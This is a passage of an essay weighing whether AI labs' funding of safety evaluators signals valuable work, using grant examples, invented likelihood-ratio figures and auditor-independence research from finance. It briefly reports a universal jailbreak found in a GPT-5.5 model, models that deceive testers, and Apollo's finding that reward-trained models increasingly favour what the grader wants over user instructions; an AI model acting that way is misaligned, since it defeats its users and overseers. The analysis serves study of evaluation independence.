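The Virology Capabilities Test is the clearest example of what the fund's money has produced. SecureBio built it to measure how well a model can help someone whose virology experiment keeps failing for no obvious reason. A model trained on every virology textbook may still be of little use here, because people usually learn to fix such problems from colleagues in the lab. The lack of that practical knowledge is one of the things that keeps amateurs from making dangerous viruses.

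The test has 322 expert-checked questions on laboratory methods that researchers could use for medicine or for harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the questions include original photographs, some taken through a microscope. These presumably make it harder for a model to rely on what it saw in training. SecureBio completed the test in the first half of 2025, and it is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

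The arrangement for the virology test is much better than OpenAI's ownership of the FrontierMath questions, because several labs can use the test and a regulator can run it without relying on a lab's own figures.

A high score is also awkward for the developer, because it suggests that the model could help someone do dangerous work and may need stronger safeguards. The contributors helped pay for a test that can count against their own products, which is fairly good evidence that lab-backed funds don't support only flattering research.

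But the labs needed such a test anyway. They had said publicly that they would check their models for biological dangers, and sharing one good test is cheaper than building several. So the grant looks like a joint purchase of equipment, and it is better evidence that the labs valued SecureBio's skill at this job than that they welcome scrutiny. The test measures only what a model knows, so a lab could run it conscientiously, publish the score and still protect the model badly.

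SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, the only early grantees whose work the Forum has described, both won another grant in the second round. Nemesys wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models help with bacterial weapons. The Forum said in June 2025, and again in its annual report that December, that the material had to be reviewed before publication to determine whether it was too dangerous to release. Giving more money to groups that have delivered is sensible, but repeat grants, like repeat contracts, give recipients hope of future income.

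The Forum has also funded research directly, including a laboratory study, paid for jointly with the pandemic-prevention nonprofit Sentinel Bio, of whether AI helps novices complete a multi-step biological procedure. One group would have a leading AI model and the other only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts was to review the results and decide whether and when to release them, whereas OpenAI's contracts reserve that decision for OpenAI. The board would have reasons to withhold some findings, but it should not withhold them to protect a company's reputation.

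### Programmes funded by individual labs

A lab can also run its own grant program. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment grants, again with Eric Schmidt's help. The grants were named after its Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Universities, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a $150,000 fellowship. Applications closed in February 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that May. A nonprofit that had hired staff in the hope of a renewal would have found that the people at OpenAI who understood its work had left or changed teams.

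Anthropic's July 2024 call for third-party evaluations was closer to procurement. Anthropic offered to pay outside organizations, including nonprofits and companies, to build tests of advanced models. A good test could serve the whole field, but Anthropic gave priority to tests for the danger levels in its own safety policy. It promised grantees contact with its internal experts but set no total budget in the call.

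The Alignment Project is more insulated from its corporate backers. The UK's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, public bodies and philanthropies. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, so OpenAI had no obvious chance to set the original research agenda. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million now available, so the project could continue without OpenAI's money.

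The first round funded 60 projects. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and that the winners included LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some of the pool therefore reached at least one safety nonprofit, although nobody can tell how much of that nonprofit's grant came from OpenAI. The institute describes the £27 million as the total available, whereas Griffin's headline says it was all awarded in this round. The institute's description fits better with Griffin's report that a second round would open in the summer of 2026.

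The OpenAI Foundation could become a far larger funder than any of these programmes. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion to health research and to what it calls AI resilience, meaning protection against AI's risks. It did not specify a share for safety nonprofits, so the amount they receive can be determined only from its individual grants.

### Which questions get asked

A grant funder can influence what the public learns by choosing which questions to fund, even if it never interferes with the results. The AI Safety Fund's second-round calls, for example, list the research it wanted. The biosecurity call covered whether models could help someone obtain dangerous viruses or hide the making of a weapon, and how developers could remove hazardous knowledge from a model. The cybersecurity call covered how well models find and exploit software flaws. The call on agents covered ways to verify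 an agent's identity and to notice when it behaves strangely.

These are worthwhile questions that any sensible funder might ask, but nearly all of them are about what a model can do or what a malicious person could do with it. None of the examples is about whether the company that built the model follows its own safety policy, gives its testers enough time, or protects the model from theft.

The calls welcomed other relevant topics, so an applicant could have proposed a study of company conduct. But the fund wanted technical research that would take no more than a year, and it judged proposals partly on whether someone could put the results into practice. Developers are the ones who put most safety measures into practice, so a tool that labs would like to adopt probably had an advantage over an unwelcome finding about them.

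The first round also funded only research on deployed models. This restriction had a practical reason, since outsiders cannot study an unreleased model without its developer's help, but the contributors were the companies that could have given that help. The restriction also excluded the period of internal use, when, as Apollo later argued, some of the worst risks may arise.

Suppose a small nonprofit wants to build a benchmark for AI-assisted virology and to study how often labs release models before finishing the tests they promised. A lab-backed fund offers $500,000 for the benchmark, but no philanthropist has yet offered to fund the study. The nonprofit does excellent work on the benchmark and publishes everything it finds, without censorship. A reader who checks the benchmark for bias will find none, even though the study of the labs has not been done.

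With an applicant's permission, the fund may also share proposals it considers especially strong with other philanthropists. This helps good researchers whom the fund can't afford to support, but it means the fund's judgment may influence how donors spend money that no lab contributed.

So far the sums are too small to set the direction of the whole field. The AI Safety Fund's two rounds total less than half of the $22.7 million that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI in a single month. They can affect a single nonprofit much more, especially one that has built a team around one kind of test and needs the next grant to keep that team employed.

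## What a payment says about the value of the work

A nonprofit that gets money from a lab can show the payment to its other donors as a kind of reference. The case for accepting the reference goes like this:

1. Labs spend money on what they value.
2. Labs can judge this work better than donors can.
3. What labs value in this work is that it lowers risk.
4. A lab's payment is therefore evidence that the work lowers risk.

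The first three claims don't have to be true every time. A payment is evidence as long as labs pay for useful work more often than for useless work, and the bigger that difference, the stronger the evidence.

*Don't default to nonprofit*, an essay by Carol and a colleague at the donation platform Manifund, makes a general version of this case to people starting AI safety projects. It advises them to ask who benefits from their work and whether any of those people can pay. Customers who dislike a product stop paying within days, whereas a nonprofit funded by donations may wait 3 to 12 months for the next decision from grantmakers, who have to guess what future people would want. Manifund charges a 5% fee on donations so that its income depends on whether people find it useful.

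Carol calls revenue a "useful proxy" for value but not proof of it, since companies can make money while harming the world. The essay also points out that a business gets paid only for benefits it can withhold from people who don't pay. An evaluator that prevents a catastrophe makes everybody safer, including people who didn't pay, so the lab's fee reflects only the lab's share of the benefit.

A staff member at Longview, which advises philanthropists, raised a related objection in the comments, writing in a personal capacity. Carol's coauthor had defended executive pay as a way of giving credit where it is due. The commenter replied that high pay shows only what a company's board thinks of an executive, and that boards have stronger reasons than grantmakers to care about profit. A donor who relies on lab payments as evidence similarly replaces a grantmaker's judgement with that of a company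 that has other goals.

### Why labs pay

Labs spend money on what they value, but they may value an evaluation for reasons that have little to do with its findings.

One is reputation. OpenAI says that outside tests protect it against blind spots and "self-confirmation", and that it invites experts in order to "foster trust in the depth of our capability evaluations and safeguards". OpenAI needs a good evaluator to find its blind spots, but it can gain trust by hiring any evaluator that other people think is good. Quality and reputation usually go together, and a lab that wants credibility will tend to hire respected groups. But a donor who already knows that a group is respected learns little from such a hire.

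*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a member of the advocacy group ControlAI, argues more harshly that evaluators depend on the labs for access and "de facto help with their PR". One reader replied that evaluators would be useful even if this were true, because legislators find it easier to require outside tests when competent testers already exist. This is a fair defence of the evaluators, but it doesn't make a lab's payment evidence that the work is valuable, because on this account the public benefits from something the lab wasn't trying to buy.

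Labs also pay because of legal and political pressure. In the week that OpenAI announced its embedded assessors, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents, ITPro reports. OpenAI wrote that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the accord it signed at the White House. ITPro took this as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, while Zvi wrote that nobody was forcing it to do anything. ITPro reads too much into the sentence, but a company facing a lawsuit and, as Mother Jones put it, "plummeting approval" has good reasons to bring in evaluators even if nobody compels it to. If a lab has to hire somebody, we learn little from the hire about whether it expects the work to lower risk, though we may learn a bit more from which candidate it chooses.

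Labs may also pay nonprofits partly to help with recruitment, but this motive is harder to observe. METR says that it needs people who might otherwise work at frontier labs, and that the labs' rising pay makes these people hard to hire. A lab that funds an outside project can see such people at work before offering any of them a job. The lab's own employees may also prefer to work for a company that supports outside safety research. Both are plausible reasons to pay, but outsiders can't tell how much they matter.

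Finally, an evaluation can help a lab build a better product. The forum post *What's the deal with evals* argues that each new test gives the labs another score to raise, even if the test was meant as a warning. OpenAI's use of its FrontierMath score to promote o3 is a reasonable example. The post concedes that almost everything worth doing has some dual use like this. A test of hacking ability may help a lab decide when to add safeguards and also show its engineers where the model is weak. The lab would pay the same amount in either case, so the payment doesn't show which use it valued.

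### What labs know, and what they would rather not know

A lab can check an evaluator's work in ways that a donor who sees only the finished report cannot. If the lab's staff have already found that a model sometimes deceives its testers, they can see whether the outside team finds this too. They also know how the model was trained, and they can tell a surprising result from a mistake in the test's software.

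A lab's advantage over a donor in judging the work is largest when the work requires the lab's own equipment, as the methodology review of gpt-oss did. OpenAI could judge quite precisely whether the assessors' comments were good. A donor would have needed to hire another expert to judge them, and few available experts have no ties to a lab.

But good judgement takes more than skill and information. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists companies' conflicts of interest among the main difficulties in deciding who should build tests of AI models, alongside the information and skill the work requires. The same conflict arises when a company chooses somebody else's test. Its researchers may sincerely think a method is weak, but they may also have looked harder for its weaknesses because they disliked the result.

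Motivated judgement can affect which subjects a lab takes seriously. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, published by a fund that raises money for AI safety, argues that labs favour research that suits their strengths, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and certain kinds of interpretability, and that outside researchers may be more willing to disagree with what labs believe. That fund benefits if donors accept these arguments, but the claim that labs favour certain subjects fits the AI Safety Fund's calls for proposals, which listed many questions about models and almost none about companies.

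Even if a lab knows that a test is well made, it has no great advantage in judging whether the test will make a catastrophe less likely. That depends on how fast AI improves, which dangers turn out to be real, and what governments do. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, noted in a 2025 call for proposals that experts disagree widely about what language models will be able to do. Lab staff take sides in that disagreement too.

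A donor can treat a lab's payment to a nonprofit as some evidence that the work is good. The lab probably knows whether the work it buys is done well, but it isn't an authority on how much of that work the world needs.

### Private and public value

The weakest claim in the argument is that labs value this work because it lowers risk. Labs do value some reductions in risk very much. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had obvious reasons to want to know what had gone wrong. No company wants another such incident, and many safety staff at the labs fear a catastrophe as much as any donor does.

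The lab's interest differs from the public's when most of the harm would fall on other people and the lab would bear most of the cost of preventing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, 5% of which the lab would bear through lawsuits and lost customers. A test would find the flaw, but fixing it would delay the launch, which would cost the lab $20 million.

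On average, repairing the flaw prevents $100 million in damage, of which only $5 million would fall on the lab. After subtracting the $20 million cost of the delay, the world gains $80 million from the repair, while the lab loses $15 million. A lab that cared only about money would pay nothing for this test, but it might pay $500,000 for a much less useful one that helped it launch on schedule.

The example shows why labs may pay the least for the findings that the public most needs. Real labs are less single-minded than the one in the example, though, and some would pay for the test.

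Some of what happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fits this pattern. The UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards that works generally, not just for one request. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this for serious cyber misuse. But the institute could not verify the final version. The first finding was clearly useful to OpenAI, because it could repair the safeguards before launch. A second round of tests by the institute might have delayed the launch and would mostly have benefited people outside the company. The failure to verify the fix may not have been deliberate, but OpenAI released the model without the institute's verification.

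The timing of outside tests also suits labs better than it suits the public. Apollo Research says that until recently evaluators often got only a model's final version, shortly before release. That is enough for a lab that wants test results for its launch documents, but Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in making this argument because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator. But METR, which takes no fees, had been arguing since January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their release. For most of two years, labs mainly bought or allowed a kind of test that leading evaluators considered insufficient.

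Labs may also underpay for work they agree is useful. If Anthropic pays for a better test of biological knowledge and its developers publish it, OpenAI can use it for free, so each lab would like another to pay. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes growing demand for independent assessments without a suitable way to fund them, and calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. A small fee may therefore reflect a lab's hope that others will pay more than any doubt about the work.

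### An illustrative calculation

A donor can use a likelihood ratio to combine these considerations. The ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The probabilities below are invented to show the method.

In this example, a group's work matters if it lowers the risk of a catastrophe enough to justify a donation. Before learning who pays the group, a donor thinks there is a 30% chance that its work matters. Suppose that labs are better than chance at finding good work but also pay many groups for publicity or other reasons, so that they pay 50% of the groups whose work matters and 30% of the groups whose work doesn't.

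The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.3, or about 1.67. The donor's starting odds are 30 to 70. Multiplying the 30 by 1.67 gives odds of 50 to 70, which is a probability of about 42%.

Among 1,000 hypothetical groups, 300 do work that matters, and labs pay 150 of those. Labs also pay 210 of the other 700. So labs pay 360 groups, and 150 of them do work that matters.

| What the donor learns | Probability if the work matters | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the work matters, starting from 30% |
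|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab pays the group | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.67 | 42% |
| A lab pays, the group publishes an unfavourable report, and the lab renews the contract | 0.3 | 0.06 | 5 | 68% |
| No lab pays a group that would accept the money | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 23% |
| No lab pays a group that refuses lab money | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30% |

The renewed contract is much stronger evidence because the more cynical reasons for paying don't explain it well. A lab that wants good publicity would normally replace an evaluator that had embarrassed it. If it renews the contract anyway, it probably finds the work useful.

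The ratio of 5 already includes the lab's first payment to the group, so a donor who moved from 30% to 42% on hearing of the first contract should not then multiply the odds by 5. In this example, the unfavourable report and the renewal multiply the odds by another 3, which takes the donor from 42% to 68%.

The answer is sensitive to 0.06, the figure a donor knows least about. A lab may renew a contract because few other groups could do the job, or because firing a critic would look worse than keeping one. If such reasons raised the figure to 0.15, the ratio would fall to 2 and the probability to 46%.

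A more suspicious donor could reasonably start with different numbers for the plain payment too. If labs tend to avoid groups that would cause them trouble, they might pay only 30% of the groups whose work matters but 40% of the rest. A payment would then lower the donor's estimate of the chance that the group's work matters from 30% to about 24%. People who disagree about whether lab money is a good sign often disagree about these two payment rates. Both sides can find some support in the GPT-5.5 case and the gpt-oss review, but neither comes close to settling what the rates are.

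Donors are also more likely to hear good news about payments than bad. Nonprofits advertise the contracts they win but have little reason to mention those that a lab declined to renew, and the contract itself may be confidential. A donor who hears only the good news will think the evidence for the value of a nonprofit's work is stronger than it is.

### Groups that refuse lab money

The last row of the table applies to METR, which does not accept payment from labs. It will have no lab income whether its work is excellent or useless, so the absence of payment should not change a donor's estimate of that work's value. The same applies to Transluce, which is taking no fee for its assessment at OpenAI.

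If a group would have taken a lab's money, not having been paid is weak evidence against the value of its work. In the example, it lowers the estimate from 30% to 23%. A donor can't tell from a funders page whether a group turned down a payment or never got an offer, so the simplest way to find out is to ask the group.

A donor who treats lab payments as evidence of value should be careful not to rank METR below a paid competitor just because labs don't pay it. That would penalize METR for a policy that makes its findings easier to trust. It makes more sense to look for another sign that labs find METR's work useful, such as repeated invitations.

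METR lists partnerships with OpenAI on o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, GPT-5 that August, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI chose METR again in November 2026, a few months after METR staff had helped write the report on the Hugging Face attack. These invitations resemble payments in that OpenAI gave up something, in this case some staff time and secrecy. They are also weaker evidence of value for the same reason payments are, since a lab can invite an evaluator for publicity as easily as it can pay one. METR accepts invitations partly to try out arrangements for outside evaluation, so their number also reflects METR's own plans.

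### Which payments say more

Five features can make a payment more informative. They are ranked here from largest effect to smallest, though the order of the middle ones is debatable.

**Use of the result in a decision.** A lab that delays a launch because of an evaluator's finding shows that it takes the finding seriously, and the delay probably costs it more than any fee. Smaller changes are weaker evidence. OpenAI revised an experiment on gpt-oss in response to assessors' technical advice, which shows that it respected the advice, but the advice didn't stop a release. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* says its author knew of no case in which an outside evaluation had forced a company to block, postpone or constrain a model. The repair of GPT-5.5's safeguards comes closer, although OpenAI made it voluntarily and the finding came from a government body.

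Open Philanthropy, a donor, counted governments' adoption of benchmarks it had funded as progress. The British and American AI safety institutes had used the biology benchmark LAB-Bench and the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The institutes weren't trying to sell either model, so their choice of benchmarks is more reliable evidence of quality than a lab's would be. But running a test before a release doesn't mean that anyone would have changed the release because of the results. The follow-up assessment that OpenAI and Transluce plan for 2027 may examine this more directly, because Transluce is supposed to get information on how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions.

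**Renewal after an unfavourable public report.** Apollo's history with OpenAI is a partial example. According to Apollo Research, their joint work found that as training by reward goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to want over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI then chose Apollo for an embedded assessment. This is encouraging, but it is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo for the new work, so it can't be counted as a renewed contract. The earlier findings also came from joint research on how models behave, which OpenAI could use to improve its training. It would be much stronger evidence of the work's value if a lab invited back an evaluator that had caught it breaking its own rules. Renewal after a favourable report is much weaker evidence, since a lab that only wanted praise would renew too.

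If OpenAI and Anthropic both pay a group, a wish to flatter one company's products is unlikely to explain both payments. In the example, two payments would raise the 30% estimate to about 54% if each lab had decided independently. Their decisions are probably less independent than that, because labs sign the same public commitments, face the same politicians, and may hire a group because a competitor did. If one shared motive explains both payments, the second adds almost no evidence, and the estimate stays near 42%. Epoch AI's engagements with four competing labs are therefore good evidence that the industry finds its work useful, but weaker evidence that the work lowers risk. Contributions to a single pooled fund shouldn't count as separate payments, because one selection process chose the grantee.

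A group that wins funding in an open competition has at least compared well with many other applicants. A grant from the AI Safety Fund's open second round is therefore stronger evidence of the value of a group's work than one from the solicited first round. The strength of that evidence depends on who judged the proposals and what they were looking for. A grant from the Alignment Project mostly reflects the opinion of the British government institute that selects the projects, not that of OpenAI, which probably makes it more useful evidence for a donor.

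Payments in this field are so small beside the labs' income that their size reveals very little about how much a lab cares about the work, though a larger payment sometimes does show that it cares more. The AI Safety Fund totals about $12 million, only part of which came from OpenAI. Sherwood News, in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion. At that rate, OpenAI took in $12 million roughly every five hours.

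A lab can contribute to a fund of this size without deciding whether the research will lower anyone's risk, although revenue is not profit and a company with large bills can care about small sums. The amount of a contract mostly reflects what the work cost, including salaries and computing. A donor would learn more from a lab that paid well above the usual rate for a particular evaluator, or that cut its own safety budget to keep one, than from the size of the grant.

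## What finance has learned about auditors paid by their clients

A payment that is small for a lab can be a large part of an evaluator's income, so it may influence what the evaluator reports. AI evaluation is too new for there to be much data on this, but researchers have studied the same problem in finance for decades.

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress required public companies to have outside auditors check their accounts. The companies pay for these audits, although investors and lenders most need them to be honest. This is the **client-pays model**, in which the party under review chooses and pays its reviewer. Many borrowers pay the credit rating agencies that judge how likely they are to repay, and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat pay the auditors who measure their pollution.

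In 1984 the US Supreme Court called the auditor a "public watchdog" who must maintain "total independence from the client at all times". *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) quotes this ruling but argues that American auditing rules make such independence virtually impossible.

An audit protects investors only if the auditor both finds errors in the accounts and reports them. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the chance that the auditor does both. Payment by the client mostly threatens the reporting, though an auditor who doesn't want to find errors may also search less carefully.

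### Fear of losing the client

Companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, and the auditor then loses more than one year's fee. The first audit of a new client is expensive because the staff have to learn how the business works. Later audits cost less, and because a rival would still have to learn the business, the existing auditor can charge somewhat more than the work costs. Economists call this yearly surplus a **quasi-rent**, and the auditor loses it if the client leaves.

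Some auditors offer a cheap first audit to win these later surpluses, a practice known as "low-balling". Moore and colleagues cite some evidence that low-balling makes auditors more willing to give in to the client, and other work that disputes this.

DeAngelo argued that quasi-rents can also keep an auditor honest. If investors find out that an auditor hid one client's error, they will stop trusting its reports, and its other clients will have little reason to pay for them. The auditor therefore risks the surplus it earns from every other client, so an auditor with many clients has more to lose by hiding an error.

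Suppose, with invented figures, that each client yields a quasi-rent of $0.4 million a year. At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth $4 million today ($0.4 million divided by 0.1). A client leaves if the auditor criticizes it. If the auditor suppresses the criticism, there is a 5% chance that somebody finds out, in which case all the other clients leave.

An auditor with 4 clients, each worth $4 million, keeps one of them by staying quiet but puts the $12 million from the other 3 at risk. Its expected loss is 5% of that, or $0.6 million, so it gains financially by staying quiet. An auditor with 40 such clients puts $156 million at risk, and its expected loss of $7.8 million is more than the $4 million it would save.

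| The auditor's clients | Value of keeping the client | Expected loss from suppression | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of equal value | $4 million | $0.6 million | Suppression |
| 21 of equal value | $4 million | $4 million | Neither |
| 40 of equal value | $4 million | $7.8 million | Honesty |
| 40, but the one with the error is worth ten times as much as each of the others | $40 million | $7.8 million | Suppression |

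If all clients pay the same fee, an auditor earns more by suppressing a criticism whenever the chance of discovery multiplied by the number of other clients is less than one. The auditor with 4 clients would earn more by being honest only if the chance of discovery were above one in three. The example leaves out fines and lawsuits, which would favour honesty. It also assumes that a criticized client always leaves. If the client left only half the time, suppression would save $2 million on average, and any auditor with at least 12 clients would earn more by being honest.

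The last row of the table is probably the most realistic, because real clients differ in size. In a study of the UK's largest audit firms, Chen, Elemes and colleagues (2022) found that the profitability of the four biggest increases with the size and complexity of their clients. A firm with hundreds of clients can still be very reluctant to lose a large one.

Researchers have not found clear evidence that bigger audit firms are better at resisting pressure from clients. Moore and colleagues cite two studies from the 1980s that found no effect of firm size. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite findings that auditors report more conservatively on clients that are large relative to the local office. Fear of losing the fee would predict the opposite, but auditors may be more careful with these clients because a failure would embarrass them most.

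DeAngelo's argument also treats the firm as one person. A partner who has spent years on a single account may lose much more than the firm does when that client leaves, and that partner decides how hard to press the client's managers.

### Shopping for a lenient reviewer

A client does not need to threaten its auditor if it can choose a lenient one at the start. Suppose a weak company has a 30% chance of getting a clean report from any given honest auditor, because its accounts are a close call. If the company can consult three honest auditors who judge independently before hiring one, the chance that at least one would give it a clean report is 1 minus 0.7³, or about 66%. Investors see only the report from the auditor the company hires.

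The effect grows if lenient reviewers win more business and strict ones have to relax their standards or leave the market. Something like this seems to have happened with pollution audits in Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Auditors and factory managers told them that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

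Borrowers can shop for credit ratings in the same way. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) describes how they approach several agencies and pick the highest rating, and how agencies respond by rating debt higher than its risk warrants to win business. S&P and Moody's, the two major agencies, settled with the US government for contributing to the financial crisis by inflating ratings of mortgage-backed securities, according to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025).

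### Income from other services

An auditor that also sells a client consulting or tax advice stands to lose more than the audit fee if the client leaves. Moore and colleagues report that by 1999, services other than auditing brought in 66% of the major accounting firms' revenue and 70% of their profits.

The best-known case is Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, which both audited and advised the energy company Enron. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that its combined fees from Enron reached about $52 million a year. In early 2001, a group of senior partners discussed whether the size of the fees alone would make Andersen look dependent on Enron. They estimated that the fees could reach $100 million a year and decided that this did not trouble them "as long as the nature of the services was not an issue".

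Enron later reduced its reported profits by $650 million and went bankrupt. Andersen's internal Professional Standards Group was supposed to hold the firm's auditors to the highest standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

Andersen had far more than 40 clients, so under a simple version of DeAngelo's argument it would have stood up to Enron. Andersen did suffer the penalty she described, losing its other clients and collapsing, but the prospect of that penalty had not been enough to make it resist. The partners may have thought discovery unlikely or persuaded themselves that the accounts were acceptable.

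Researchers cannot tell from the Enron case how much the consulting income mattered, because Andersen would have wanted to keep a large audit client anyway. To separate the two motives, they need to compare many companies, and a failed reform made this possible. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to ban auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited. The accounting firms lobbied hard against the ban, members of Congress put pressure on the SEC, and it settled for requiring companies to disclose what they pay their auditors for each kind of work.

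*The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) compared what companies paid their auditors for services other than audits with signs that the companies had adjusted their accounts to make profits look better. Companies that paid more for these other services were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts. They also had larger discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that ordinary business does not explain. Companies that paid higher audit fees showed fewer of these signs. Share prices tended to do worse on the day a company revealed high fees for other services, so investors seem to have been worried about them.

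The evidence was mixed even within this data. The working paper *The Relation Between Auditor's Fees for Non-Audit Services* (2002) used statements companies filed between February and June 2001 and found no link between the fees and other earnings targets.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, tested for bias in going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the coming year. Managers dislike these warnings, so an auditor that wanted to protect its consulting income should issue fewer of them. They found no significant link between the warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. They suggested that market incentives, such as protecting the auditor's reputation, outweighed the wish to please the client.

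Both results could be right. An auditor is more likely to face questions when a company fails a month after a clean report than when an adjustment lifts profits a cent above the forecast, so a biased auditor would be more likely to give way on the adjustment. But Frankel and colleagues found a correlation, and a company that is growing fast or changing its business might both buy more advice and need more unusual adjustments, whoever audits it.

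The measures of audit quality are also crude. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* notes that studies may find no effect because going-concern opinions and discretionary accruals are too weak as signs of audit quality to reveal one. In *Measuring Audit Quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng use specific deficiencies that the SEC or private law firms have alleged in particular audits. These are closer to what investors care about, but they cover only audits that drew allegations. Moore and colleagues list three studies that suggest consulting fees biased auditors and six that make the conclusion controversial. This evidence makes it reasonable to suspect that side income does some harm, but the amount is unknown.

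### Bias without dishonesty

In DeAngelo's model, the auditor knows about an error and decides whether to hide it. Moore and colleagues argue that deliberate corruption is probably the exception and that most biased auditors believe their own reports.

Auditors must make many judgements with no obviously correct answer, such as how many of a bank's customers will fail to repay their loans. People with a stake in the answer tend to accept the evidence that suits them and look for faults in the rest. An auditor's role adds to this bias, because the client writes the accounts and the auditor only approves or rejects them. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more willing to endorse someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves.

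Small concessions can also grow. In one example from Moore and colleagues, an auditor lets a client use a method that is barely acceptable. The next year the client goes slightly past the limit, and the auditor says nothing because objecting would mean explaining why the first year was fine. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year they are both covering it up, though the auditor never made a single decision to commit fraud. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts.

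Experiments give some support to the idea that people come to believe their biased judgements. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that ties to somebody with an interest in the answer easily influenced participants' judgements, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' public statements matched their private assessments, which suggests that they believed what they said. A real audit is very different from an experiment, because professionals follow standards and check one another's work. But Moore and colleagues (2006) cited research in which professionals were prone to the same kinds of bias as everyone else.

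If this account is right, an auditor's sincerity is poor evidence of independence. A representative of the accounting profession told the SEC in 2000, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being", and he may have believed it. Doctors say much the same about gifts from drug companies, despite ample evidence that the gifts influence them.

Unconscious bias also makes the usual remedies less effective, because fear of punishment works best on people who know they are doing wrong. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, testimony to the SEC from 2000, Max Bazerman objected that the debate had defined the problem as intentional corruption, which threats and moral appeals might solve. The commissioners were looking for an email or memo that proved an auditor had sold its opinion, but a biased auditor who thinks the accounts are fine would never write one. The industry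 replied that nobody had shown a single audit to be tainted by such a sale.

Disclosure may also help less than it seems to. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) describes earlier research in which disclosure made bias worse, because advisers felt free to act on a conflict once they had disclosed it. Readers who know about a conflict can discount the advice, but they have to guess by how much.

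### When S&P began to charge borrowers

Most studies of auditors compare companies that all pay their own auditors, but in different amounts. Bond ratings allow a more direct test, because S&P changed who paid it. S&P charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging issuers, the companies whose bonds it rated. Moody's had made the same change four years earlier.

In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. General economic changes are an unlikely explanation, because they should have affected both agencies' ratings.

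Ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, according to Jiang and colleagues' 2011 summary of the research, which covered bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. A rise of that size reduced the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. The rise was modest, and no investor would have noticed it in a single rating.

The ratings rose only for bonds on which S&P could expect higher fees or whose credit quality was lower. S&P had more to gain from satisfying clients who paid higher fees, and issuers of lower-quality bonds had more to gain from a better rating.

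But higher ratings can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same change and found that the agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default. When they were more optimistic than an agency paid by investors, the company tended to be more profitable later. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency better access to private information. S&P might have been too pessimistic before 1974, when it had less information.

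This objection is serious. It fits the rise for weaker borrowers fairly well, since private information probably matters most when a company's prospects are in doubt. It explains the link with expected fees less well, unless agencies also did more thorough work for clients that paid more. The two findings are compatible if payment gave the agencies better information and also made them somewhat more lenient.

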